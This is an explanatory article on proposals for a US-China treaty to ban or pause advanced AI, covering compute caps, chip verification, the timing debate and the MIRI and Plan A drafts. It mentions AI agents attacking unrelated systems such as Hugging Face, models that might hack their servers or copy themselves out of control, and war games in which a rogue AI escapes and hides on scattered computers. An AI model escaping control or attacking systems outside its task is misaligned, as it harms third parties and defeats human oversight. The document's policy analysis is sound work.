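# Negotiating a treaty to ban advanced AI after its dangers become visible, and the role of promises to share the benefits

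## The treaty in question and the terms of the debate

A ban treaty on advanced AI would be a binding agreement between states that forbids developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit, either permanently or until agreed conditions are met. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts aim at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The drafters mainly fear that people would lose control of it and that humanity might not survive, but they also cite war, misuse and an extreme concentration of power. Experts disagree about the odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if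 AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

Suppose that one of two rival states leads in AI by some months, meaning that the other would need that long to reach the leader's present level. The leader could propose a halt now, while many politicians in both capitals still doubt that the danger is real. It could also wait for undeniable evidence, but by then the dangerous system might already exist, or a halt might be impossible to police. Whenever the leader opens talks, the rival will want to know what it gains by stopping in second place. The leader can offer a share of AI's benefits, but the rival has to believe that the leader will keep its promise once it no longer needs the deal. In late 2026 the leader is the United States and the rival is China, and the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI.

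### Kinds of agreement

"A treaty to stop AI" can mean different things. One is a permanent ban on some class of AI. Few people draft treaties in that form, and the nearest example is a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, describes the proposal as giving up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead.

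A conditional ban lasts until the parties agree that the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one led by the United States and China. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They think meeting them could take decades. If the conditions are hard enough to meet, such a ban may differ little from a permanent one. Carlsmith objects to standards as high as formal proof of safety, because other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while the world waits.

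A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. PauseAI, a campaign group quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. In a unilateral pause, one state or company stops while its rivals remain free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a unilateral American pause began. Anthropic's conditions for a pause are similar to PauseAI's. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company holds that a meaningful pause needs several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to check the others.

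A cap on training compute sets a numerical limit on the processing power used to train an AI system. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips and is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted articles that prohibit any system trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose the same ceiling and would require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup>. The ceiling is low, since they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as much compute as it allows. Both drafts are also conditional bans. Miotti would let an international agency lift the limit on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

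A non-proliferation deal restricts who may have the technology but lets the front-runners keep developing it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that accept the safeguards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips, while the United States and its allies might train the largest systems in a joint project. Such an agreement could slow the spread of dangerous AI without halting its development.

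### What "visible" can mean

Much of the argument about timing depends on visible capability, meaning a dangerous AI ability shown so clearly, in tests or in events, that governments can no longer reasonably doubt it. People use the same phrase but disagree about what would count.

The evidence might come from a controlled test. In July 2026 two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Evaluators can run such tests before a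 model's general release, so this kind of evidence tends to come early. It carries most weight with specialists and security agencies. Sceptics can correctly object that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained an intentional path for the attacker. Tests also cannot be run until the dangerous system exists, and Belfield points out that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developers have trained it.

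Real-world harm gets the attention of people who never read test reports, but nobody chooses when it happens. In the best-known case so far, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the incident as a grave warning, but he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Harm on that scale would convince far more people of the danger, but it would also do far more damage.

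Danger could also become visible when AI does most AI research, the point at which many expect an intelligence explosion, or very rapid AI progress. Scher and colleagues think that this could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, so a government that waits for this sign may have little time left to negotiate. Employees of AI companies are best placed to see this happening. According to IFP, a policy institute in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That is still well short of most of the work, and outsiders have to take such figures largely on trust.

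These kinds of evidence may arrive in any order, and people who agree that the world should wait for visible danger may be waiting for events years apart. Some think part of the wait is over. In June 2026 Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", citing above all the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Amodei still opposes a halt, so accepting the evidence does not settle what a government should do.

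### From negotiation to a treaty in force

Even governments that want a treaty need time to make one. Negotiators first settle a text, which governments then sign. Signing usually signals that a state intends to join, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's main duties. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty under its own rules, which in the United States require the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The duties begin when the treaty enters into force, typically once an agreed number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. Miotti's draft follows this pattern, lets states join later by accession, and adds a 60-day wait before entry into force.

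The whole process can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Miotti's models, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A delay of that length could outlast the intelligence explosion that Scher and colleagues describe. If two governments needed to act faster, they could order a halt by executive decision and finish the treaty afterwards, though a successor could cancel such an order more easily than a treaty.

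A treaty's institutions may still be incomplete when it enters into force. Miotti's text obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith over an enforcement agency and access for independent inspectors, so both would have to be established afterwards. Scher and colleagues prefer to build up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that need less political will. Belfield also expects a long process, and notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to develop.

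### Why the drafts control chips and data centres

A treaty needs verification, so that each party can check that the others are complying, and inspectors need something they can find and count. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, which are easier to track than software that fits on a drive or researchers who can work anywhere. Belfield projects that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

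Few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict nuclear exports. Scher and colleagues propose using this concentration to track new chips, locate existing ones, and forbid anyone to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

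Compute is only a proxy for what a system can do, and it becomes less reliable with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen to a third each year. At that rate, what takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years. Miotti therefore proposes that the parties review the threshold every year, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research outright, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

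### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads China in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In the spring of 2026, American government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with a US model released eight months earlier, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported. In July, Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have caught up, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had, but British and American cyber tests published a week after the model's release found it well behind. By late November, the headline estimate in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was a gap of up to nine months.

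Estimates of the gap based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are less steady. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, a record low. Two months later Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown from 4 points in January to 18. Part of that increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for agents. Points do not convert neatly into months, but seven to nine months is a fair working estimate of the American lead in released models. The gap in hardware looks much wider. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times the computing power of DeepSeek.

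In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for a treaty, the present gap between American and Chinese models may matter less than the gap that would remain if the Americans slowed down. Some of China's capability is home-grown, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If a large part comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the American lead would last longer than the present gap suggests.

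### Promises and the trouble with them

Benefit-sharing means giving other states part of the gains from AI without much changing the balance of power. Power-sharing means giving them control, technology or military strength that does change it. The line between the two is not always clear. Belfield's main incentive, for example, is access to advanced chips, which can run a hospital's software or train a rival's next model. The drafts mention benefit-sharing only briefly. Miotti devotes one sentence to it, a duty to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join.

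Any such offer faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot prove that it won't. Carlsmith gives a simple model of when a state would be tempted to race. If the state builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on its own terms. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10% and the order that follows is a compromise. Suppose the state values extinction at zero and its own order at one. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise. The state therefore does better by holding back if it values the compromise more than about 56% as much as its own order. Carlsmith concludes that the race can resemble a stag hunt, in which each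 player wants to cooperate if the other will, more than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

The risks can change after the treaty is signed, however. Suppose the leader's research cuts its own risk from 50% to 5%. Rushing is now worth 0.95, and even a risk-free halt would satisfy the leader only if it valued the compromise almost as much as ruling alone. Rushing successfully might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all other states. A rival that foresees this has reason to distrust the promise from the start. The leader can try to reassure the rival with a costly signal, an act that a party with worse intentions would be unlikely to perform, such as placing its own data centres under foreign inspection.

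### Three positions

Some people expect states to agree to a treaty only once dangerous capabilities are obvious, so they would prepare now and negotiate then. Carlsmith is close to this view. He thinks political will could change dramatically as evidence accumulates, and he urges governments to "build the brakes" beforehand, though he also favours serious effort towards restraint today. Others want an agreement as early as possible. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so states that wait for clear signs of one may stop too late.

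Opponents of a ban reject it at either date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But he does want laws that slow development, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

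## The case for negotiating once dangerous capabilities are visible

The argument for a late agreement rests on the claim that extra time is worth most once dangerous capabilities are visible. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might change economies and governments, made this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but he was sympathetic to another letter that year that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. He takes the danger seriously, and disagrees with people who want to stop now mainly about when to stop and who should stop.

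### Shulman's argument

Shulman thinks extra time would be most valuable during an intelligence explosion, when developers would be trying to align systems that might hack the servers they run on, and governments might fear an AI takeover or the loss of their nuclear deterrents. He argues that if developers would otherwise have two months, having six months or two years could make an enormous difference. Four extra months would triple the time available. Adding four months to five years of slower progress would lengthen that period by less than 7%, and researchers would spend the added time studying weaker systems.

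Shulman also expects politics to favour waiting, because clear evidence of spectacular capabilities would create far more momentum for costly measures than warnings do. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that in domestic bargaining, people who fear AI should look for policies that add a lot of safety without greatly annoying those who don't, and that an early pause is close to the opposite. Shulman agreed, and would put a pause far down his list of requests to politicians, below intense work on alignment and giving governments the means to stop companies from cutting corners disastrously.

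An early pause could also make a later one harder. Shulman thinks that a voluntary pause might use up the chance to stop later, when it would matter more, and that it would shift influence towards whoever ignored it. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the letter about extinction but not the one about a pause. If only the signatories stopped, the companies least worried about the danger would gain ground. The same would happen between states. The United States and its allies lead in making chips, and the 2023 letter would have restricted the training of large models while leaving every country free to build chip factories and server farms.

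People who write about AI strategy use "burning a lead" to mean that a front-runner gives up part of its head start to gain time for safety work. A state seven months ahead can burn at most seven months before its rival catches up. Shulman would save those months for the period when AI is automating AI research.

Shulman therefore thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that regulates the pace of progress during that period. The next best is a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six months on safety instead of two, or even a year or more. The worst might be a very close race in a free-for-all between companies. So he opposes an early pause by one country or a few companies, though he said he might see things differently if all the great powers backed a binding agreement. He also welcomed a US executive order of the time that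 required companies to report on the training of powerful new models, since it let the government watch for danger without giving up the lead.

The claim about political will is the easiest part of this argument to doubt. Shulman treats willingness to pause as something like a limited supply that a government can use only once. It may instead grow with practice, because officials who have halted one training run know how to halt another. Or an early pause that achieved nothing visible might discredit the next. Neither possibility has been tested. The events of 2026 do support his view that evidence moves politicians. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting. Campaigners for a pause can fairly reply that they helped to spread those worries.

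### Should the leader stop alone?

Shulman later returned to the subject in an online discussion with campaigners for a pause. He wrote that if the US and Chinese governments believed AI might overthrow them, each could stop its own companies from building it, but they would have to be much more convinced of the risk to cooperate with each other. Until they had a durable agreement, he argued, an American slowdown would shrink the US lead over China, leaving less time for alignment work and less room to pause when the danger was greater.

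Shulman compared the problem with nuclear disarmament. He supports agreements that shrink arsenals, but he would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons at once and then face extortion from Russia and China. Small unilateral cuts can be a good gesture because a deterrent remains, but a country that gives up a lead in AI loses much more. One participant had argued that campaigners should demand everything they want and compromise only in negotiations. Shulman answered that the full demand should then be an agreement between states. He also urged campaigners to consider what would happen if they achieved their intermediate goals but not their final one, since a pause that left America and China level in AI could be worse than no pause.

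Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, defended stopping now. She held that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, though she too saw a pause by everyone as the ideal. She also thought a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause, because if American companies stopped, their competitors would have no new frontier research to imitate and would take longer to find the same insights themselves. In her view, the danger is already too great, so governments should stop first and settle the technical details afterwards.

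Another participant listed three ways in which a unilateral pause might not make the race closer. The rival might overtake the leader and get far enough ahead to have more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less need to hurry and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling the leader's chips. The participant suggested imagining that China had credibly paused alone, and asking how many of the reasons to welcome that would also apply to an American pause.

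Shulman accepted that all three could happen but thought the first two less likely. The present American lead of seven to nine months supports his view of the first, because a pause would have to last much longer than that to put China comfortably ahead, and few American governments would tolerate it. The second would require Chinese leaders to be racing mainly out of fear of the United States. Shulman partly agreed that a follower that copies the leader would slow down too, but he still expected the gap to shrink, and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

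### What copying does to a lead

Much more is now known about how Chinese developers keep up with American ones. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The practice is well documented, but sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one reason among several. American officials have an obvious interest in making the stronger claim. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of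 the Americans with a small fraction of their computing power, which would be difficult without substantial borrowing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls much of China's AI progress "parasitic" on America's (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026). Besides distillation and suspected espionage, he cites public information, such as Anthropic's success with coding agents, which showed other companies where to invest. He concludes that slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI.

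Suppose that the leader is *L* months ahead and halts for *T* months, and that a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on new work by the leader. During the halt the follower advances by (1 − *d*)*T* months, so the remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *d*)*T*. With a lead of seven months and a halt of six, an independent follower would end up one month behind, while a follower that got half its progress from the leader would end up four months behind. The leader keeps its whole lead only if *d* is one, meaning that the follower can make no progress by itself. For any smaller value, Shulman is right that the gap narrows, though it may do so much more slowly than he feared.

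Even this calculation may overstate the benefit of a pause. A halt in training would leave today's American models on sale, and Chinese developers could keep distilling them until they drew level. Relying on copying would do little to slow them before that point, but they would then find it hard to go much further alone. So Elmore's claim holds best for a long pause, which could slow progress worldwide, and Shulman's for a short one, which would mostly use up the American lead. If American companies could prevent distillation, they would lengthen their lead without pausing, which suits Shulman's strategy better than a pause of either length.

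### Plan A

Shulman did not describe how a deal at the critical moment would come about. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described such a deal in detail and called it "Plan A". Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors recommend it. They choose what the United States does and then try to predict how everyone else would respond.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains what leads to the negotiations. In the late 2020s, several "Mythos moments", alarms like the one over Claude Mythos's hacking abilities, convince the US government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts still warn that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares the American fears and knows it is losing, which makes an enforced tie an improvement.

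Kokotajlo is less sure of China's motives. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI today, and probably believe that time is on their side. While they believe both, they have little reason to sign. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they see that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because leaders who are ahead tend to think things are going well.

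Under the deal, governments forbid intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace. Companies publish what they do in the data centres where they train models, including their methods, while customers' use of AI stays private. Slower progress and open research let companies in many countries catch up, which keeps any one of them from gaining overwhelming power. Each side can also destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The chips might stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code, or each country might build in places that the other could seize, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each government regulates its own companies, while inspectors and monitoring equipment let the other government see what those companies do.

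| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China sign. All new training stops for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived this year without the deal. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at AI as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment. |
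| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, after researchers have solved alignment. |

Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), said the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Life would still change very fast. The authors expect the economy to grow by about 85% a year in 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans to have paid jobs by 2036–37.

They doubt that a longer halt would last, so they do not recommend one. They want to use the pause for alignment research while it holds, since the dangers to it grow with time. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left less than three years after it took effect. A hidden project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.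 Better chips and methods would also make dangerous training possible on ordinary university hardware, and then neither side could check the other. Kokotajlo says that he might switch to a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls "Plan S", if he came to believe that states could keep such a deal for decades.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system they believe is safe, most likely in the early years, when they have the least experience. He also fears that the deal will break down, perhaps after a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

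### Objections to Plan A

If the treaty broke down, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it, because the two countries would keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), a Russian-language commentary on the plan, estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, compressing a year of change into about two weeks. Kokotajlo has a similar worry, though his example is a year shrinking to a month, and this is why the plan lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this threat would deter cheating the way nuclear weapons deter attack, because China might gamble that Washington would tolerate a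 violation to protect its own data centres, and with them much of its economy. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should badly hurt the country that does it, so that neither country uses the threat in a quarrel over tariffs, and that a state facing total defeat would still carry it out.

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A focused on the wrong thing. One argued that limits on data centres cannot save anyone if researchers are free to discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader would restrict the spread of new AI research by law, whereas Plan A makes companies publish it. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter warned that if only governments shared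 such discoveries, America and China could each run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Another proposal was to let research on methods continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which its proponent thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

The political objection is harder to answer. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones America is least likely to accept. If America kept a decisive advantage instead, China would see the deal as containment. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, goes further, arguing that China would break any such agreement while America obeyed it, and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. On access to algorithms, Kokotajlo replies that American secrets leak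 so badly that China probably has them already. That makes the concession smaller than it looks, but a president would still have to defend it in public. Kokotajlo also notes that America would keep its lead in compute throughout.

In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over AI research completely. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for that event is the end of 2028, so he thinks a deal in 2029 is about as likely as not to come too late. His group has also run about 100 war games, in most of which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems in the months around the automation of AI research. In a fair number of them, though not most, the American and Chinese players suddenly agree to shut AI down, usually after a system has escaped or gone rogue, when it is too late. Three or four games ended with most data centres shut, a rogue AI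 hiding on scattered computers, and at least one government running a secret project. The games show what the players find plausible, which may be a poor guide to what presidents would do. Still, they support Shulman's expectation that alarm creates political will, and suggest that his strategy could fail because the deal comes a few months too late.

Games that began with the two governments already committed to something like Plan A went better on average, but some still went badly. In roughly two of them, the governments cut computing power without opening up research, made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new American administration lifted the restrictions.

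### Starting at home

Kokotajlo now wishes that the scenario had begun with the United States introducing regulation and then inviting China to match it. He was persuaded partly by a critique from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks that domestic concerns may drive policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo thinks that Beijing would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already made some sacrifice by restraining its own companies. Starting early would also protect against a breakthrough during negotiations.

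His main suggestion is to make AI companies spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training, instead of the roughly even split he believes they have now. He thinks this might slow progress by 25% to 50% and let China catch up "only a little bit". How far China would catch up depends on how much it copies. If the United States moved at half speed for a year, it would make six months' worth of progress. An independent rival would make twelve months' worth and close the gap by six months. A rival that relied on America for half its progress would make nine months' worth and close the gap by three, which is still a large part of a seven-month lead. At three-quarters speed, the independent rival would gain three months and the dependent one a month and a half, which is closer to his description.

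Kokotajlo and Shulman both want an international deal at the critical moment, but they disagree about what the leader should do beforehand. Shulman would save the whole lead for that moment, while Kokotajlo would use some of it now to make a deal more likely. Kokotajlo's approach makes more sense if AI might start automating its own research sooner than expected, because a government that doesn't recognise the critical moment won't benefit from having saved its lead.

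### Anthropic's six weeks

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing down, which Atlantic Council experts assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

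In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off. But a small number is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and other companies are not required to wait.

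The same six-week delay could be much more useful later. If AI were already automating AI research and Anthropic expected to have two months for its most important safety work, six more weeks would increase that time by three-quarters. Anthropic could wait that long without being overtaken only if its nearest competitor were at least six weeks behind or had agreed to stop too. The delay is also a weak signal to China, since Beijing can infer little about what the American government would accept from a company's decision to wait.

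## The case for an agreement as early as possible

A government that saves its lead for the critical moment has to recognise that moment when it comes, and people who want an agreement now doubt that any government will. Most of the detailed work on their side comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Its best-known members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, aims to prevent that.

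### The unknown threshold

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so it makes sense to brake early. Similarly, AI developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and any one of many advances could prove irreversible. A new system might copy itself beyond its developer's control, or improve AI so fast that its successors arrive before anyone has studied it. Waiting for indisputable evidence of the danger might therefore mean waiting until a catastrophe has happened.

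A treaty also has less to control if it takes effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Inspectors then only need to prevent large training runs, and people can keep using the models they have. Once a dangerous model exists, Scher and colleagues point out, inspectors must also control how people run it, which requires more intrusive checks. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem, because running it could produce more efficient methods that make up for the limits on chips.

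This is also why they reject the idea of racing ahead and then using the lead to work on safety. Scher objects that such plans leave perhaps a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Supporters of these plans hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research in that time. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust the work of systems that might be misaligned. They concede that the plan might succeed, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

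The fog argument does not by itself show that now is the time to stop, since it would have applied just as well in 2020. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026), developers had trained about 30 models by 2025 with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling. None of those models caused a catastrophe. That record is little evidence about what the next models will do, but the case for stopping now still needs some reason to think that danger is near. Two such reasons are the attack on Hugging Face and the growing share of AI research that AI does. Both are also the kind of visible sign that people who favour waiting have in mind, so the two camps may be closer in 2026 than in 2023.

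*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a related gap in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but they give much less support for the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that states must agree to one now. The case for an early agreement depends more on the practical claim that an agreement gets harder to make and enforce every year than on the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

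### What gets harder with time

Treaties take years to negotiate, and the institutions that enforce them take years to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, dates from 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its present work. An AI treaty would have to create such an agency, since none exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website. Scher and colleagues allow states 120 days after a treaty takes effect just to gather their chips into monitored buildings. They also cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use even when a hostile state owns them.

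While governments wait for an agreement, developers install more chips in more places. Governments may also start building secret data centres as they come to see superintelligence as a military matter. Advance notice of a treaty could make this worse by giving them time to hide chips before inspectors arrive. Scher worries that the United States and China might each divert some chips and a few top scientists to a secret project.

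Better methods weaken any limit on computing power, and a single invention can cut the compute needed by more than the usual threefold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a year, a drop that would take nearly four years at the usual rate. The draft leaves training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unmonitored, so its limits could become obsolete very quickly if the higher figure is even roughly right.

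Restrictions on research are easier to enforce while people do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of them are critical. Inspectors could interview many of these people and track where they work. If AI systems did the research instead, inspectors would have to find out what millions of running copies were working on.

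The AI industry also has more to lose from a ban with every data centre it builds. Scher notes that the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large. The chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025, though that is a stock-market value rather than a sales figure. The AI industry's owners and workers therefore have far more reason to resist a ban than the makers of refrigerants did.

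A late agreement would have some advantages, since verification tools should improve and old unregistered chips will wear out or become obsolete. But research on those tools can begin without a treaty, and a late treaty cannot easily undo the spread of chips and methods.

### What the MIRI draft would do

Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so, and also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article III would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could tighten limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

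Article IV limits training according to the compute it uses:

| Kind of training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
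| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft sets a separate limit for older models because companies have already released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many powerful ones. People can copy these weights freely, and no treaty can undo that. The draft therefore lets people run such models but tries to stop anyone from improving them much.

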